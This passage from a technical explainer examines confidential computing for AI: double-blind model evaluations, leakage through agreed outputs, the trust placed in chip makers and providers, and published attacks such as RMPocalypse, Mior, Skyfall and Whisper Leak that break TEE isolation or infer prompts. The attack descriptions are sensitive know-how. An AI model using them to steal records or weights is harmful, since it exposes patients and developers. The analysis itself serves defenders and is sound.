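5. Once both have approved, the TEE runs the test and sends the result to the agreed recipients.

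The approved list might allow a function that adds two tables of numbers but not one that opens a network connection. Hidden inference code could then process the test questions but not send them to the developer. The list for the evaluator's hidden code must be stricter, because the code's results go back to the evaluator and could include a copy of the weights.

Anthropic, the UK AI Safety Institute and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, tried an early version in 2024. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that the three organizations used the old language model GPT-2 and five rows from a biology dataset as public stand-ins for the secrets. The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Transferring the files, running the test and returning the results took 71 seconds of that. Agreeing on and approving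 the computation took most of the rest. The evaluator could see the model's full architecture, which a developer would normally want to hide.

In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a test with real secrets on both sides. AVERI, a research institute that evaluates AI, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with questions from the unreleased part of AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. The questions covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. The test ran on an NVIDIA H100 and an Intel TDX virtual machine in Google's cloud. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own questions. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators could not see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the questions or the answers.

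The technical report by Trask and colleagues gives reasons to qualify the second half of that claim. Gemini's inference code combined open-source functions with Google's own, which would have taken too much engineering to replace, so the evaluators could not inspect or restrict all the code. Google publishes the source of the operating system inside the TEE, but outsiders cannot reproduce the builds exactly because the builds include private signing keys. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation report, so Google, as both model owner and provider, controlled some of the evidence that was supposed to make trust in it unnecessary. AVERI knew about the uninspected code and accepted the arrangement. The pilot made it harder for Google to obtain the questions, but the evaluators still had to trust that Google had not built in a way to get them.

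*Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a prototype that tests a model in a TEE and publishes the signed results, so that users can later check that the model they are using passed. The prototype used Llama-3.1, whose weights are public. In medicine, MLCommons' MedPerf platform has tested encrypted imaging models in the same Google product that AVERI used.

### What the agreed output gives away

Multi-party computation does not limit what a party can infer from the agreed output, and neither does a shared TEE, even one running perfect code. For example, the first hospital can subtract its own 12 from the total of 42 to find what the rest contributed.

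A model's outputs can reveal its weights. Suppose a secret model calculates a risk score as y = w<sub>1</sub>x<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>x<sub>2</sub>, with weights of 3 and −2. An evaluator who submits (1, 0) and then (0, 1) gets back 3 and −2, which are the weights. For a model of this kind with n weights, n inputs are enough. A large language model is far more complicated and usually returns text, so nobody can read off its weights this way, but someone with enough of its answers can train another model to imitate it.

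The developer can reduce this risk by limiting the number of questions and releasing only an overall score. In the Gemini test, AVERI's staff graded the answers themselves, so they had to see the full answers. Pattern Labs and Anthropic count resistance to weight extraction from a running model as part of keeping the model confidential.

Totals can reveal information about individuals too. Suppose a clean room allows only counts of at least 20 patients. A hospital asks how many patients have a certain disease and gets 42. It then asks how many have the disease and were not born on a particular date, and gets 41. If the hospital knows that only one patient in the data was born on that date, and knows who it is, it learns that this patient has the disease, even though both counts were above the minimum.

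If two hospitals pool their records to train a model in a TEE, the gradients stay inside, so the server's operator cannot use them to infer the records, as it could in federated learning. But the finished model may have memorised some of the records, and anyone allowed to use it may be able to extract them.

*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) shows that language models in TEEs can also leak what other parties have just given them. In one example, Alice holds a note about a 54-year-old smoker with chest pain, and Bob wants to know whether the symptoms fit stable angina. A helpful model might repeat details from the note in its answer. Duddu and He train the model to resist requests for such details and add a monitor that rewrites any answer that appears to contain them. They report negligible leakage, with a loss of less than six percentage points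 on other tasks. Their tests can't rule out that some question will still extract details, and the data owner has to define in advance what counts as sensitive.

Differential privacy gives a mathematical limit instead. It adds random noise to a calculation so that no single person's record can change the result much. If D and D′ are two datasets that differ in one person's record, and M is the calculation, then for every set S of possible results,

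P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> × P(M(D′) ∈ S).

The number ε sets the strength of the protection. At ε = 0.1, including a patient's record can make any result at most about 10.5% more likely. For a simple count, this requires noise with an average size of about 10, so a true total of 42 might come out as 35 or 51. An error of that size would make a count of 42 nearly useless but hardly matter for 42,000. The protection also weakens with each query. Ten queries at ε = 0.1 give a combined ε of up to 1, which can make a result about 2.7 times as likely.

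This guarantee protects individual patients, but it does not hide a hospital's approximate total or protect a model's weights. The hospitals must also know that the training program added the noise, which they cannot tell from the finished model. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) proposes using a TEE to make such training verifiable, even on older GPUs.

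## Who must still be trusted: chip makers, code authors and verifiers

A TEE's guarantees rest on the fourth premise, that the people who make the hardware and those who vouch for it are honest and competent. A TEE moves trust from the people who operate a machine to those who design its chips, sign its firmware and check its attestation reports. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025), an audit of a Google service by the security firm NCC Group, explains that some of this trust always remains because a chip must have access to the data it computes on, so whoever designs and builds it could add a hidden channel that sends the data out.

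### The trusted parties on one machine

In the hospital's case, the developer's program runs on an Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP processor with NVIDIA GPUs. The table lists the parties that could still expose the patient records even if the cloud company's administrators cannot.

| Party | Role | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Intel or AMD | Designs the processor, signs its firmware and certifies the keys that sign attestation reports | Copy data out of the TEE, or certify a key that an ordinary computer holds |
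| NVIDIA | Does the same for the GPU | Expose weights and records in GPU memory |
| Cloud company, as a supplier | Provides some firmware and virtual devices | Hide a fault in code that outsiders cannot inspect |
| Verifier | Compares reports with the expected values | Approve a machine that should fail |
| Authors of the software inside the TEE | Write the inference program, operating system and libraries | Include a leak, by design or by mistake |
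| Whoever builds that software | Turns source code into the finished program | Add a function that the source code lacks |
| Manufacturers and shippers | Deliver the hardware to the data centre | Replace a component on the way |
| Authors of the hospital's own software | Check the report and encrypt the prompt | Skip the check |

The cloud company must still be trusted because, according to Cohere's security documentation, its platform supplies some of the closed-source components that Cohere's confidential product depends on.

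A failure by any one of the eight parties is enough to expose the records. If each had an independent 1% chance of failing in a given year, the chance of at least one failure would be 1 − 0.99<sup>8</sup>, or about 7.7%.

Intel alone fills several roles in attestation. Google Cloud's *Remote attestation overview* divides TDX's root of trust, the hardware and keys that every report depends on, into three parts. Intel's TDX module takes the measurements, a set of registers stores them, and an Intel enclave signs the report. The hospital cannot independently verify that Intel did all this honestly.

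Chip makers can also make mistakes. A 2026 essay on the security blog Unmitigated Risk lists several cases. In February 2025, Google found that AMD's processors used an insecure hash to check signatures on microcode, the low-level code that controls how a processor carries out instructions. An attacker could therefore load malicious microcode. In March 2026, a researcher named Ermolov extracted a root key for Intel's SGX from a Gemini Lake processor. The key is stored in hardware fuses, so Intel cannot replace it with an update.

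Verifiers make mistakes too. According to the same essay, SGX.Fail (2022) showed that machines kept their "trusted" status for months after their flaws became public. A verifier also needs a reliable list of correct measurements, and few vendors publish one. In a December 2025 IDC survey, 84% of organisations said checking attestations was their main difficulty with confidential computing.

Many customers will therefore leave the checking to someone else. If they leave it to the cloud provider, they are trusting the provider again. Intel sells a checking service, Trust Authority, that is independent of the cloud provider, but customers who rely on it must still trust Intel. Cohere uses Trust Authority and offers its customers an optional second service that checks it.

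### Protection from an administrator and from the company

A claim that "the provider" cannot read the records can mean protection from administrators, where no employee or small group of employees can read them by abusing their rights. It can also mean protection from the company, where the provider could not read them even if its management decided to.

Shutting out administrators protects a workload from a bribed employee or an intruder with a stolen account, but not from a change of company policy or a court order addressed to the company. This difference is greatest when one company operates the machines, designs the chips and verifies the reports. An employee who controls the servers would not normally also control the chip design or the signing keys, but the company controls all three.

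AWS is in this position with Nitro Enclaves, its own form of TEE. An enclave is a virtual machine with no permanent storage, no direct network access and dedicated hardware resources. AWS designed the system for the cloud, and Unmitigated Risk credits the design with avoiding many of the problems that come from customers sharing a processor. The customer writes the program inside the enclave and can check its measurement. But AWS builds the isolating hardware and hypervisor and also signs the report, so even a perfect check shows only that AWS vouches for its own machine. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a flaw in the hypervisor could let an attacker break the isolation or forge the signatures.

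Trail of Bits has examined Nitro Enclaves and described potential bugs that could compromise them. NCC Group, another outside firm, examined AWS's restrictions on its operators and reported in 2023, but its audit cannot cover anything AWS has changed since. Nitro therefore offers technical protection from administrators, while protection from AWS as a company depends on its service terms and reputation.

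### A provider that checks its own evidence

Google's Private AI Compute runs Gemini models for features on users' phones, using data such as private messages and photos. According to Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), the servers that receive and route requests run in AMD confidential virtual machines. The models run on TPUs, Google's AI processors, on a platform that Google says offers protection comparable to a typical TEE. Google's Titan security chip is the root of trust for the servers' attestation.

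A phone relies on Google's internal systems to check the server:

1. The phone encrypts its request for a public key that it already knows. A Google key service called Keystore holds the matching private key.
2. The receiving server sends its attestation report to Borg Prime, the system that coordinates tasks across Google's network.
3. If the report matches Google's internal reference values, Borg Prime gives the server a signed, time-limited token.
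4. Keystore decrypts messages for the server only if it presents a valid token.

NCC Group spent 100 person-days reviewing the design and its code. Anderson and colleagues concluded that the system gives users strong protection from malicious insiders, because a rogue administrator should not obtain private data even with hypervisor rights on many servers. But Google could still expose the data if it, "as a whole organization, decides to do so". For example, it could make Borg Prime issue a token to an altered server that sends copies of the data elsewhere.

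The auditors call this power unavoidable and say they know of no commercially reasonable safeguard that Google left out. They are right that it is unavoidable in the hardware, since Google designs the TPU. Their claim about safeguards is less convincing for the software, because Apple already lets outsiders see which programs its servers may run, and Google plans to let outside experts inspect its attestation evidence.

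The audit reported 11 findings, of which three were medium risk, four low risk and four informational. It did not cover the AMD platform or the phone apps. The auditors were not permitted to inspect crash records directly, so Google showed them over a shared screen that a crash produced no copy of memory. Google publishes hashes of the programs its servers run, but at the time only Google and auditors it admitted to its internal systems could check whether a component had been compromised. The documented procedure also did not explain how to validate the keys that endorse each program, so anyone following it would have accepted an attacker's keys.

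Phones connect through relays that Cloudflare and Fastly operate, which does give users some protection against Google as a company. The relay has access to the user's internet address but cannot read the request, which it passes to Google's server without the address. The server can read the request, so a message that names its author still reveals who sent it.

Timing can also help identify who sent a request. If only one phone contacts Google's sign-in server just before a request arrives, Google can guess that the phone sent it. A user who regularly uploads very large documents is also easier to pick out. Anderson and colleagues consider timing the most prominent remaining privacy risk, partly because a lone insider could attempt the matching with little chance of detection. Google replies that its many users create enough noise to make such matching difficult.

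The 2025 design of Private AI Compute discards a user's data when the session ends. In September 2026, Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026) presented a persistent memory that would work across a user's devices. Pogorelec's *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (2026) reports this memory as planned. Stored data give an intruder or a court more to seek than a single session does, so the memory's safety will depend heavily on who controls its keys.

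### How a public log exposes a secret change

Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles requests that are too demanding for an iPhone, iPad or Mac. In the original version, which dates from 2024, Apple designs the chips, writes the server software and runs the data centres. This concentrates power as much as Google's design does, but Apple limits what it can do in secret by publishing its software. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes the procedure:

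1. Apple adds the measurement of each software version to a public transparency log.
2. Each server attests to the version it runs.
3. The user's device looks for that measurement in the log, and encrypts its request only for servers whose software is listed.
4. Apple publishes the software within 90 days, so that researchers can inspect it and compare it with the logged measurement.

The log is append-only, which means Apple can add entries but cannot remove or change one without detection. A simple way to build such a log is to calculate a new fingerprint after each entry:

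h<sub>n</sub> = H(h<sub>n−1</sub> ‖ m<sub>n</sub>).

Here m<sub>n</sub> is the new measurement, h<sub>n−1</sub> is the previous fingerprint, ‖ joins the two and H is a hash function. If Apple deleted the third entry, every fingerprint from the third onwards would change, and anyone who had saved an old one would notice. Practical logs usually arrange the hashes in a tree, which lets a device check one entry among a million with about 20 hashes.

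Suppose Apple wanted to read one doctor's requests and wrote a version of its server software that copied them. If Apple left this version out of the log, the doctor's phone would not send it anything. If Apple listed it, the entry would stay in the log, and researchers would expect to see the matching software, where they might find the code that copies requests.

Apple also makes it hard to target one person. An outside company's relay hides the phone's internet address, and the credential that authorises a request does not identify the user. Only a few servers can read each request. If the service had 10,000 servers and a phone encrypted each request for 20 of them, one compromised server could decrypt about one request in 500, and the attacker could not choose whose. To catch a particular doctor's messages reliably, Apple would have to run the altered version on many servers, and more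 people might notice.

Administrators cannot log in to Apple's servers remotely. The servers have no general-purpose logging, and only approved types of operational data can leave them. Apple photographs each server's components at high resolution before sealing the server, then checks it again when it reaches the data centre, while an outside observer monitors the process.

### What a log cannot prevent

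A log makes some attacks easier to detect, which raises e, the probability of detection in the earlier rule for when cheating is worthwhile. But a log cannot retrieve data that someone has already copied, and Apple's 90-day limit could allow a malicious version to run for weeks before outsiders see its code.

Listing a program does not make it safe, either. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a flaw in Private Cloud Compute that Apple paid Drinor Selmanaj $150,000 for finding. The flaw was a path traversal, in which a specially written file path makes a program reach outside the folder it is supposed to use. *Apple Pays Sentry Founder $150,000 for Private Cloud Compute Vulnerability* (Amir, 2026) reports that it let an attacker write files with the system's highest privileges and redirect operational data from the AI service. A phone would have accepted the flawed version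 because it was on the list. A company could also disguise a deliberate leak as a mistake of this kind.

Researchers have to find such faults mostly in compiled programs, because Apple publishes only part of the source code. Without all of it, they cannot use reproducible builds to check that the source matches the running software.

A company could also try to show one user a false log. To detect this, outsiders need to compare the fingerprints that different devices receive. Apple writes the software on both the phone and the server, so a phone update could remove the check.

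The log's protection also depends on chips reporting their measurements accurately. If a chip reported an approved measurement while running other software, the phone would find that measurement in the log and send the request. According to its page on these audits, Apple commissions an independent examination of its controls over how servers join the service. The examination can expose poor procedures, but it does not replace inspecting the chip design.

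### Dividing the roles among companies

In June 2026, Apple announced that it would also run Private Cloud Compute on Google's servers, as MacRumors' *Apple's Private AI Will Run on Google's Servers* (2026) reported. This version uses Intel processors with TDX, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's Titan chips. Google operates the machines, but users' devices trust only software that Apple has approved.

Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes two safeguards against a dishonest or compromised supplier. Apple keeps an append-only ledger of the Google hardware in the service, which makes it harder to substitute another machine. For components that could leak user data if compromised, the attestation must rest on at least two roots of trust from independent companies. If each root had a 1% chance of failing and the failures were independent, the chance that both failed would be 0.01%. The failures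 would not be independent if a single attacker could reach both companies.

Apple counts the firmware and operating system on Google's hosts as part of the trusted computing base, rather than relying on the TEE alone to keep them away from user data. It also applies its rules on publication and administrator access to them. This gives researchers more code to check, but also a chance to find faults in software that most TEE designs treat as hostile.

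The arrangement is meant to protect users from Google as a company as well as from its administrators, since Google neither approves the software nor supplies all the hardware evidence. It does less to limit Apple's power, because Apple still decides which software its devices accept. Apple planned to phase in the full protections during a summer preview. In July, InfoQ (2026) reported that the original service on Apple's own chips would continue alongside the new arrangement and that an updated security guide was due later in the year.

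In Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp, AMD and NVIDIA supply the protected hardware, while Meta runs the machines and writes both the server software and the app that checks the attestation. Meta cannot sign AMD's attestation reports, which gives users some protection that AWS's and Google's designs lack. But Meta could write a version of the server software that copied messages, and an app that accepted that version. Whether anyone noticed would depend on how much of the server software and the app outsiders could inspect.

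Trail of Bits and NCC Group both audited the service. NCC Group spent 115 person-days on its review and considered the privacy protection strong, but warned of critical dependencies and remaining routes of attack, according to CyberInsider. NCC Group reported 21 findings, according to heise online's *Writing Help*.

Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) includes several findings about anonymity. In two of them, changes of encryption or credential keys could reveal who users were, because someone who receives a key that few others have stands out even if a relay conceals their internet address. In another finding, Meta could single out clients by region.

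Meta had revised its white paper twice by October 2026, but diversion and relay remained concerns for the way its app checks the server. Users who do not trust Meta can avoid the service, which Meta (2025) said must be optional. Meta also said that people could keep messages in sensitive chats out of AI features.

The table compares the designs. "Meant to hold" assumes that the hardware and software work as intended.

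| Design | Who makes the protected hardware | Who writes the server software | Who checks the evidence | Protection from an administrator | Protection from the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Nitro Enclaves | AWS | AWS writes the hypervisor, the customer the enclave program | The customer or a key service, relying on AWS's signature | Meant to hold | Mainly contracts and audits |
| Google Private AI Compute | Google and AMD | Google | Google | Meant to hold, apart from clues in timing | Hides the sender, not the content |
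| Apple Private Cloud Compute on Apple chips | Apple | Apple | The user's device, using a public log | Meant to hold | Can expose secret changes to server software, but not to chips |
| Apple Private Cloud Compute on Google Cloud | Intel, NVIDIA and Google | Apple controls the service's software | The user's device | Meant to hold | Meant to shut out Google; Apple still approves the software |
| Meta Private Processing | AMD and NVIDIA | Meta | The user's WhatsApp app | Meant to hold, subject to flaws in the attested connection | Meta cannot sign the chip makers' evidence, but controls the server software and the app |

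### Court orders

A court order can compel a whole organisation to act, so it tests whether users are protected from the company itself. Anderson and colleagues consider a court forcing Google to cooperate with Cloudflare or Fastly to identify the sender of a request. They regard this as the most plausible way for the companies to combine what they know. They also expect such cooperation to become detectable once Google lets outsiders verify its server software.

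The best argument for a TEE is that a company cannot hand over what it does not have. Microsoft could give the FBI recovery keys for encrypted laptops because it had stored them. A provider that never holds readable prompts or their keys would have to write, approve and deploy new software to comply. That is a heavier demand than searching a database, and the company has more grounds to contest it. If phones accept only publicly listed software, the new software would also have to appear on the public list, even if the order required the company to keep silent.

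The best counterargument is that a government can choose which company to compel. All the chip makers and providers in the table are American, so one government has authority over all of them. An order to a chip maker could be especially hard to detect. With the maker's help, someone could create a valid-looking report, with the measurement of an approved program, for a machine that is not a TEE, and the transparency log would show nothing unusual. Apple requires two independent roots of trust, so the government would have to compel two companies, but it might be able to do that.

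This second route is hypothetical and would put the chip maker's business with every other customer at risk. A hospital is more likely to face ordinary demands for stored records, and a TEE that keeps no readable copies protects well against those. A hospital that fears secret cooperation between a government and a chip maker would need to keep its most sensitive records off that maker's hardware in the cloud.

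## What a malicious host can do with software alone

The first premise, that the hardware keeps the host out of the workload's memory, has to hold against an administrator working remotely, who can change the hypervisor, the host's operating system and the BIOS (the firmware that starts the machine). Since 2025, researchers have repeatedly used these powers to break the isolation of AMD's SEV-SNP. Even if a TEE has no such flaws, the administrator can still partly control and observe the workload.

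### What the host controls when the TEE works

The host can stop a confidential virtual machine or refuse to start it, and this loss of service can lead to a loss of privacy. Suppose the hospital's software switches to an ordinary AI service at the same cloud company whenever the confidential one fails to answer. An administrator could block the TEE, then read the records on the unprotected machine. To prevent this, the hospital has to set its software to wait or report an error instead.

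The hypervisor also controls when the virtual machine runs. It can interrupt the workload so often that only one instruction executes at a time, a technique called single-stepping. This lets an attacker choose the exact moment to look for indirect clues about the data, though it does not reveal any data directly. Researchers have built single-stepping tools for both AMD's and Intel's designs.

The virtual machine depends on the host for network packets, disk contents and interrupts, the signals that tell a processor something needs attention. A malicious host can falsify any of these. *WeSee* (2024) sent malicious interrupts to an SEV-SNP virtual machine, whose operating system responded as if they were genuine. The attack obtained a web server's encryption keys, changed firewall rules and opened a command line with full rights. It exploited a weakness in how software inside the TEE handled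 messages from the host, so developers have to treat every such message as hostile.

### Conversation topics from encrypted replies

An AI service usually streams its reply, sending each token as the model produces it. Encryption hides the text but not its length, because the ciphers in common use add only a fixed number of bytes. If a reply begins "No signs of pneumonia", the service sends one word at a time, and encryption adds 30 bytes to each, an observer sees packets of 32, 35, 32 and 39 bytes and can infer that the words have 2, 5, 2 and 9 letters. Many phrases fit that pattern, but a long reply provides hundreds of such measurements, along with the time between packets.

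In *Whisper Leak* (2025), McDonald and Bar Or of Microsoft recorded encrypted replies from 28 language models and trained classifiers to pick out questions about money laundering from packet sizes and timing alone. They estimated that for many of the models, a classifier could find 5% to 20% of these conversations without a false alarm, even with 10,000 unrelated conversations for every one on the topic.

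The study concerned network observers, such as internet companies and governments, and did not test TEEs. But the cloud company's equipment carries the same packets, so its administrators can make the same measurements. McDonald and Bar Or tested random padding, sending tokens in batches and inserting extra packets as defences. Each made the attack less accurate, but none stopped it completely. A hospital that does not need to watch a discharge summary appear word by word can ask for it in a single message, which reveals only the total length and the time taken.

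### Clues from caches, ciphertext and power

The host also shares parts of the processor with the workload, including caches, which are small, fast memories that hold recently used data. By observing which parts of a cache are in use, the host can infer which addresses the workload reads, though not the data stored there. Sometimes the addresses alone reveal the data. For example, a tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, looks up each piece of text in a table, so the addresses it reads depend on the words in the prompt. TDXRay (2026), by researchers at UC San Diego, the German research centre CISPA and Google, used these addresses to reconstruct users' prompts word for word from an Intel TDX virtual machine.

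The attack did not break any encryption, and Intel tells programmers to guard against cache-timing attacks themselves, so the result does not contradict Intel's stated guarantee. For the hospital, it would still be about as harmful as a copy of the memory, because the prompts contain the patient records.

Model weights can leak through side channels too. HyperTheft (2024) extracted them from changes in a TEE's ciphertext. PowerHooK, an attack on AMD processors, infers parts of encryption keys from the processor's own power readings, which software can collect. AMD says PowerHooK is another way to exploit known vulnerabilities and depends on access to those readings.

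AMD takes a similar position in its response to *SNPeek*, a research toolkit for finding such leaks. It describes all the techniques as already known, documented and outside what SEV-SNP is meant to prevent. Its Zen 5 processors can hide ciphertext from the hypervisor and protect the performance counters that some of the attacks use. For the rest, AMD advises developers to write "constant-time" code, whose timing does not depend on secrets, and to avoid letting secrets determine which addresses a program reads. Cryptographic software often works this way, but it adds a lot of work for a tokenizer. To hide which of 100,000 table entries it needed, a simple version would have to read all 100,000 for every token.

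### Attacks on AMD's record of page ownership

Other attacks defeat protections that AMD does promise. SEV-SNP records who owns each page of memory in its Reverse Map Table, which is stored in ordinary memory. Once the table is working, it protects itself along with everything else, but AMD's security processor must first set it up correctly and must be able to rely on what it reads from and writes to memory. Between October 2025 and November 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich published five attacks that undermine this arrangement.

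Several attacks target debug mode, which lets the host read a virtual machine's memory. SEV-SNP stores the debugging permission and the attestation measurement in a page that only the security processor is allowed to change. An attacker who can alter this page can turn on debugging even if the customer has forbidden it, or replace the measurement.

*RMPocalypse* (2025) exploited a gap between the protection that covers the reverse map table during start-up and the one that takes over afterwards. A malicious hypervisor could compromise the entire table by changing eight bytes. The attack affected all three processor generations that support SEV-SNP (Zen 3, 4 and 5) and worked every time. The researchers could read and change protected memory, and forge the measurement in attestation reports. AMD released fixes in October 2025 (The Hacker News, 2025).

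*FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) describes an attack on the connections inside the processor instead. The BIOS, which AMD's design treats as untrusted, configures part of the network that carries data between the processor's components. The security processor is supposed to check this configuration, but a modified BIOS could still divert the security processor's writes. The security processor then reported a successful start-up even though the table was incomplete. The attacker needed control of the hypervisor and the BIOS but no physical access. According to Tom's Hardware, the researchers confirmed the attack on Zen 5 processors. The attacker could turn on debugging after the customer had checked the attestation, and the virtual machine would not detect the change.

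Two related attacks did not need a modified BIOS. In *BREAKFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026), the hypervisor changed the addresses of devices inside the processor, which made the security processor write values the attacker chose. *STALEUS* (Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) changed a setting so that the security processor and the main processor cores could read different values at the same address. The security processor might then act on out-of-date information, or the main cores might overwrite what it had just written. This attack succeeded every time on a Zen 4 and a Zen 5 processor.

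Schlüter and Shinde also used Staleus to bias Linux's random number generator inside a virtual machine. An attacker might be able to use this to make the private key of an attested TLS connection predictable.

### Mior

*Mior* (November 2026) corrupts the ownership table differently from Fabricked. During start-up, the researchers redirected some of the security processor's writes to the memory of a graphics card they controlled. They believe the security processor reads the values back to check them, and the card could return the values it expected. Start-up finished without an error, but part of the real table remained uninitialised, including the entry that protects the table itself.

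*New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes the tests. The team turned on debugging for a virtual machine that had it disabled, then read and changed the machine's memory. This worked in all 1,000 attempts. In a separate test, the team copied a harmless virtual machine's measurement into a malicious one, whose attestation reports then described the harmless software. A hospital that received such a report could send its records to a program written to steal them.

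Mior needs control of the hypervisor and the BIOS, plus a device such as a graphics card. AI servers usually contain devices of this kind already, though the researchers did not show that every model would work. They tested only one processor, an EPYC 9135 from the Zen 5 generation. They consider Zen 3 and Zen 4 potentially affected but had no suitable machines whose BIOS they could change. AMD's option for hiding ciphertext did not stop either attack.

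### Skyfall and StackWarp

Skyfall, which a team from ETH Zurich and Google published in the same week, recovers data that the processor has left in its cache, without tampering with the ownership table. To find data quickly, the cache uses a short code calculated from each address, and different addresses can have the same code. According to *SKYFALL*, an attacker can exploit such a match to learn a value that the attacker could not read directly.

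The leftover data in this case come from a virtual machine's saved registers. If the hypervisor deliberately makes the virtual machine fail to start, the processor loads part of that saved state but does not clear it as it usually would. The researchers recovered register values and a disk-encryption key from a test machine, but they had modified its operating system to pause while the key was in the registers. A real attacker could not count on such a pause, though the researchers say that single-stepping could achieve the same effect. A developer's key for encrypted model weights would be exposed in the same way if it passed through the registers.

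Skyfall builds on the Transient Scheduler Attacks, a group of flaws in AMD processors that became public in July 2025. It exploits gaps in the protections AMD had already issued against them.

StackWarp, by contrast, breaks integrity by letting a host shift the stack pointer, the value that marks where a program's temporary data are, inside a protected virtual machine. *StackWarp* (Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues, 2026) reports that SEV-SNP cannot guarantee integrity while simultaneous multithreading is on. This feature lets one processor core run two streams of instructions at once.

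### The record for Intel and NVIDIA

Intel's most serious recent flaws are in its migration software, which helps move a running TDX virtual machine from one server to another. OffSeq's *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday* (2026) reports that Intel disclosed three critical vulnerabilities in this software in November 2026, including one that could let an attacker run code remotely. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-44685* (2026) lists a flaw in the same software, rated 9.3 out of 10 for severity, that lets an attacker bypass authentication by impersonation. Neither entry gives measured success rates. Intel has released patches.

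Researchers have not shown an attack on TDX's start-up comparable to Mior, but that is weak evidence that none exists. Schlüter and colleagues originally meant to study both Intel and AMD, but gave up on Intel because its checking mechanism is proprietary and undocumented. AMD had published enough code and documentation to make the work possible. Intel's approach may still be safer, because Intel supplies its own signed software to configure the connections inside the processor, whereas AMD lets the motherboard's maker configure many of them and then checks the result.

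The closest counterpart for NVIDIA's GPUs is Gu and colleagues' examination of the H100, which did not determine whether the registers a hostile host can still read are harmless. An attacker may not need to break the GPU, because the GPU driver in the confidential virtual machine holds the keys for traffic between the virtual machine and the GPU. A host that can read the virtual machine's memory could obtain those keys, along with any prompts and weights that pass through it.

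The table compares the attacks on AMD's guarantees that researchers have demonstrated in published work. "Attestation" means the attacker could make the hardware misreport what was running.

| Attack | What failed | Access needed | Tested or affected | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackWarp | Integrity | Hypervisor, with multithreading on | Processors up to Zen 5 | From June 2025 |
| RMPocalypse | Secrecy, integrity, attestation | Hypervisor | Zen 3, 4 and 5 | October 2025 |
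| Fabricked | Secrecy, integrity, attestation | Hypervisor and BIOS | Zen 5; AMD also issued fixes for Zen 3 and 4 | 26 November to 15 December 2025 |
| Staleus | Secrecy, integrity | Hypervisor | Zen 4 and 5 | 26 November to 15 December 2025 |
| BreakFAST | Secrecy, attestation | Hypervisor | Production machines | AMD bulletin, May 2026 |
| Mior | Secrecy, integrity, attestation | Hypervisor, BIOS and a device such as a graphics card | One Zen 5 processor | Security firmware dated 12 August 2026; platform firmware planned for December |
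| Skyfall | Secrecy | Hypervisor | EPYC server processors | Microcode dated 12 August 2026; platform firmware planned for November |

The dates come from AMD's notices where these are public, such as *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* for StackWarp and *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access* for Staleus. Each is the date AMD released a fix, mostly to server makers. Cloud companies then had to obtain the update and install it on their machines.

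### Are these ordinary bugs?

One view is that these flaws are like those in any complex product. Researchers report them, the maker fixes them and customers update. AMD handles many of them in routine bulletins. A February bulletin (AMD, 2026) included two more flaws that could damage the integrity of SEV-SNP memory, each rated only 1.8 out of 10 for severity. For Fabricked, fixes for server processors were ready about four months before the details became public.

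Supporters of this view can also point out that ordinary virtual machines are easier to attack. Rocha and Correia copied one's memory with a single command, and no update would have stopped them, because the hypervisor was working as intended. Mior requires expert knowledge, a modified BIOS and unpatched firmware. If the cloud company gives control of the BIOS and the hypervisor to different teams, a single dishonest employee may not be able to carry out the attack.

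The opposing view is that a TEE's guarantee is only as good as its latest firmware, and the record since 2025 supports it. When AMD released its fixes for RMPocalypse in October 2025, it had already received reports of Fabricked, Staleus and BreakFAST. It released fixes for Fabricked and Staleus in late November and December. A hospital that insisted on the newest firmware in October would have sent its records to machines with flaws known to AMD but not to the hospital.

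The EPYC 9135, a Zen 5 processor, went on sale in October 2024. RMPocalypse affected every Zen 5 processor until October 2025, and Mior worked on the 9135 both with and without the fix for Fabricked. Until August 2026, therefore, no available firmware for the 9135 would have stopped all the attacks in the table. This does not mean that anyone used these attacks against a customer. An attacker would have had to find the flaws independently, and the published demonstrations took place in laboratories.

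Severity scores can understate the problem. RMPocalypse scored 6.0, according to SecurityWeek's *RMPocalypse*, and Fabricked scored 5.9. The scoring system lowers the score when an attacker needs administrator rights, which makes sense for most software, but customers use a TEE to keep the administrator out. AMD's score for Fabricked also counts a loss of integrity but no loss of secrecy, even though the researchers could read a virtual machine's memory.

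This matters more the longer a secret stays in the machine. A patient record may be there for a few seconds, so an attacker has to be ready when it arrives. Model weights may stay in memory for months, and a host that learns of a flaw during that time can still copy them unless the developer has already moved them to patched machines.

### What attestation says about firmware

Attestation lets a customer refuse a machine that lacks a known fix. AMD's notice on Fabricked, *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026), lists the lowest safe version number for each processor family. The number is 5 for the EPYC 9005 series, which includes the EPYC 9135, so the hospital's software should reject a server that reports version 4.

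This check can work even against attacks that falsify reports. In the Mior test, the security processor signed a report with a false measurement, but the processor's signing key depends on its firmware version. A report from a machine with old firmware should therefore still be identifiable as such, and a hospital that required the fixed version would reject it. The check would fail if an attacker obtained the signing key for a newer version.

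Checking a single minimum version is not enough, because AMD numbers its security firmware and microcode separately. The fix for Fabricked raises the firmware version, and the fix for StackWarp raises the microcode version. Sometimes the attestation report itself has to be updated before it can show a fix. SecurityWeek reported that when AMD blocked the loading of malicious microcode on its processors, some machines needed a further firmware update before virtual machines could verify the protection through attestation.

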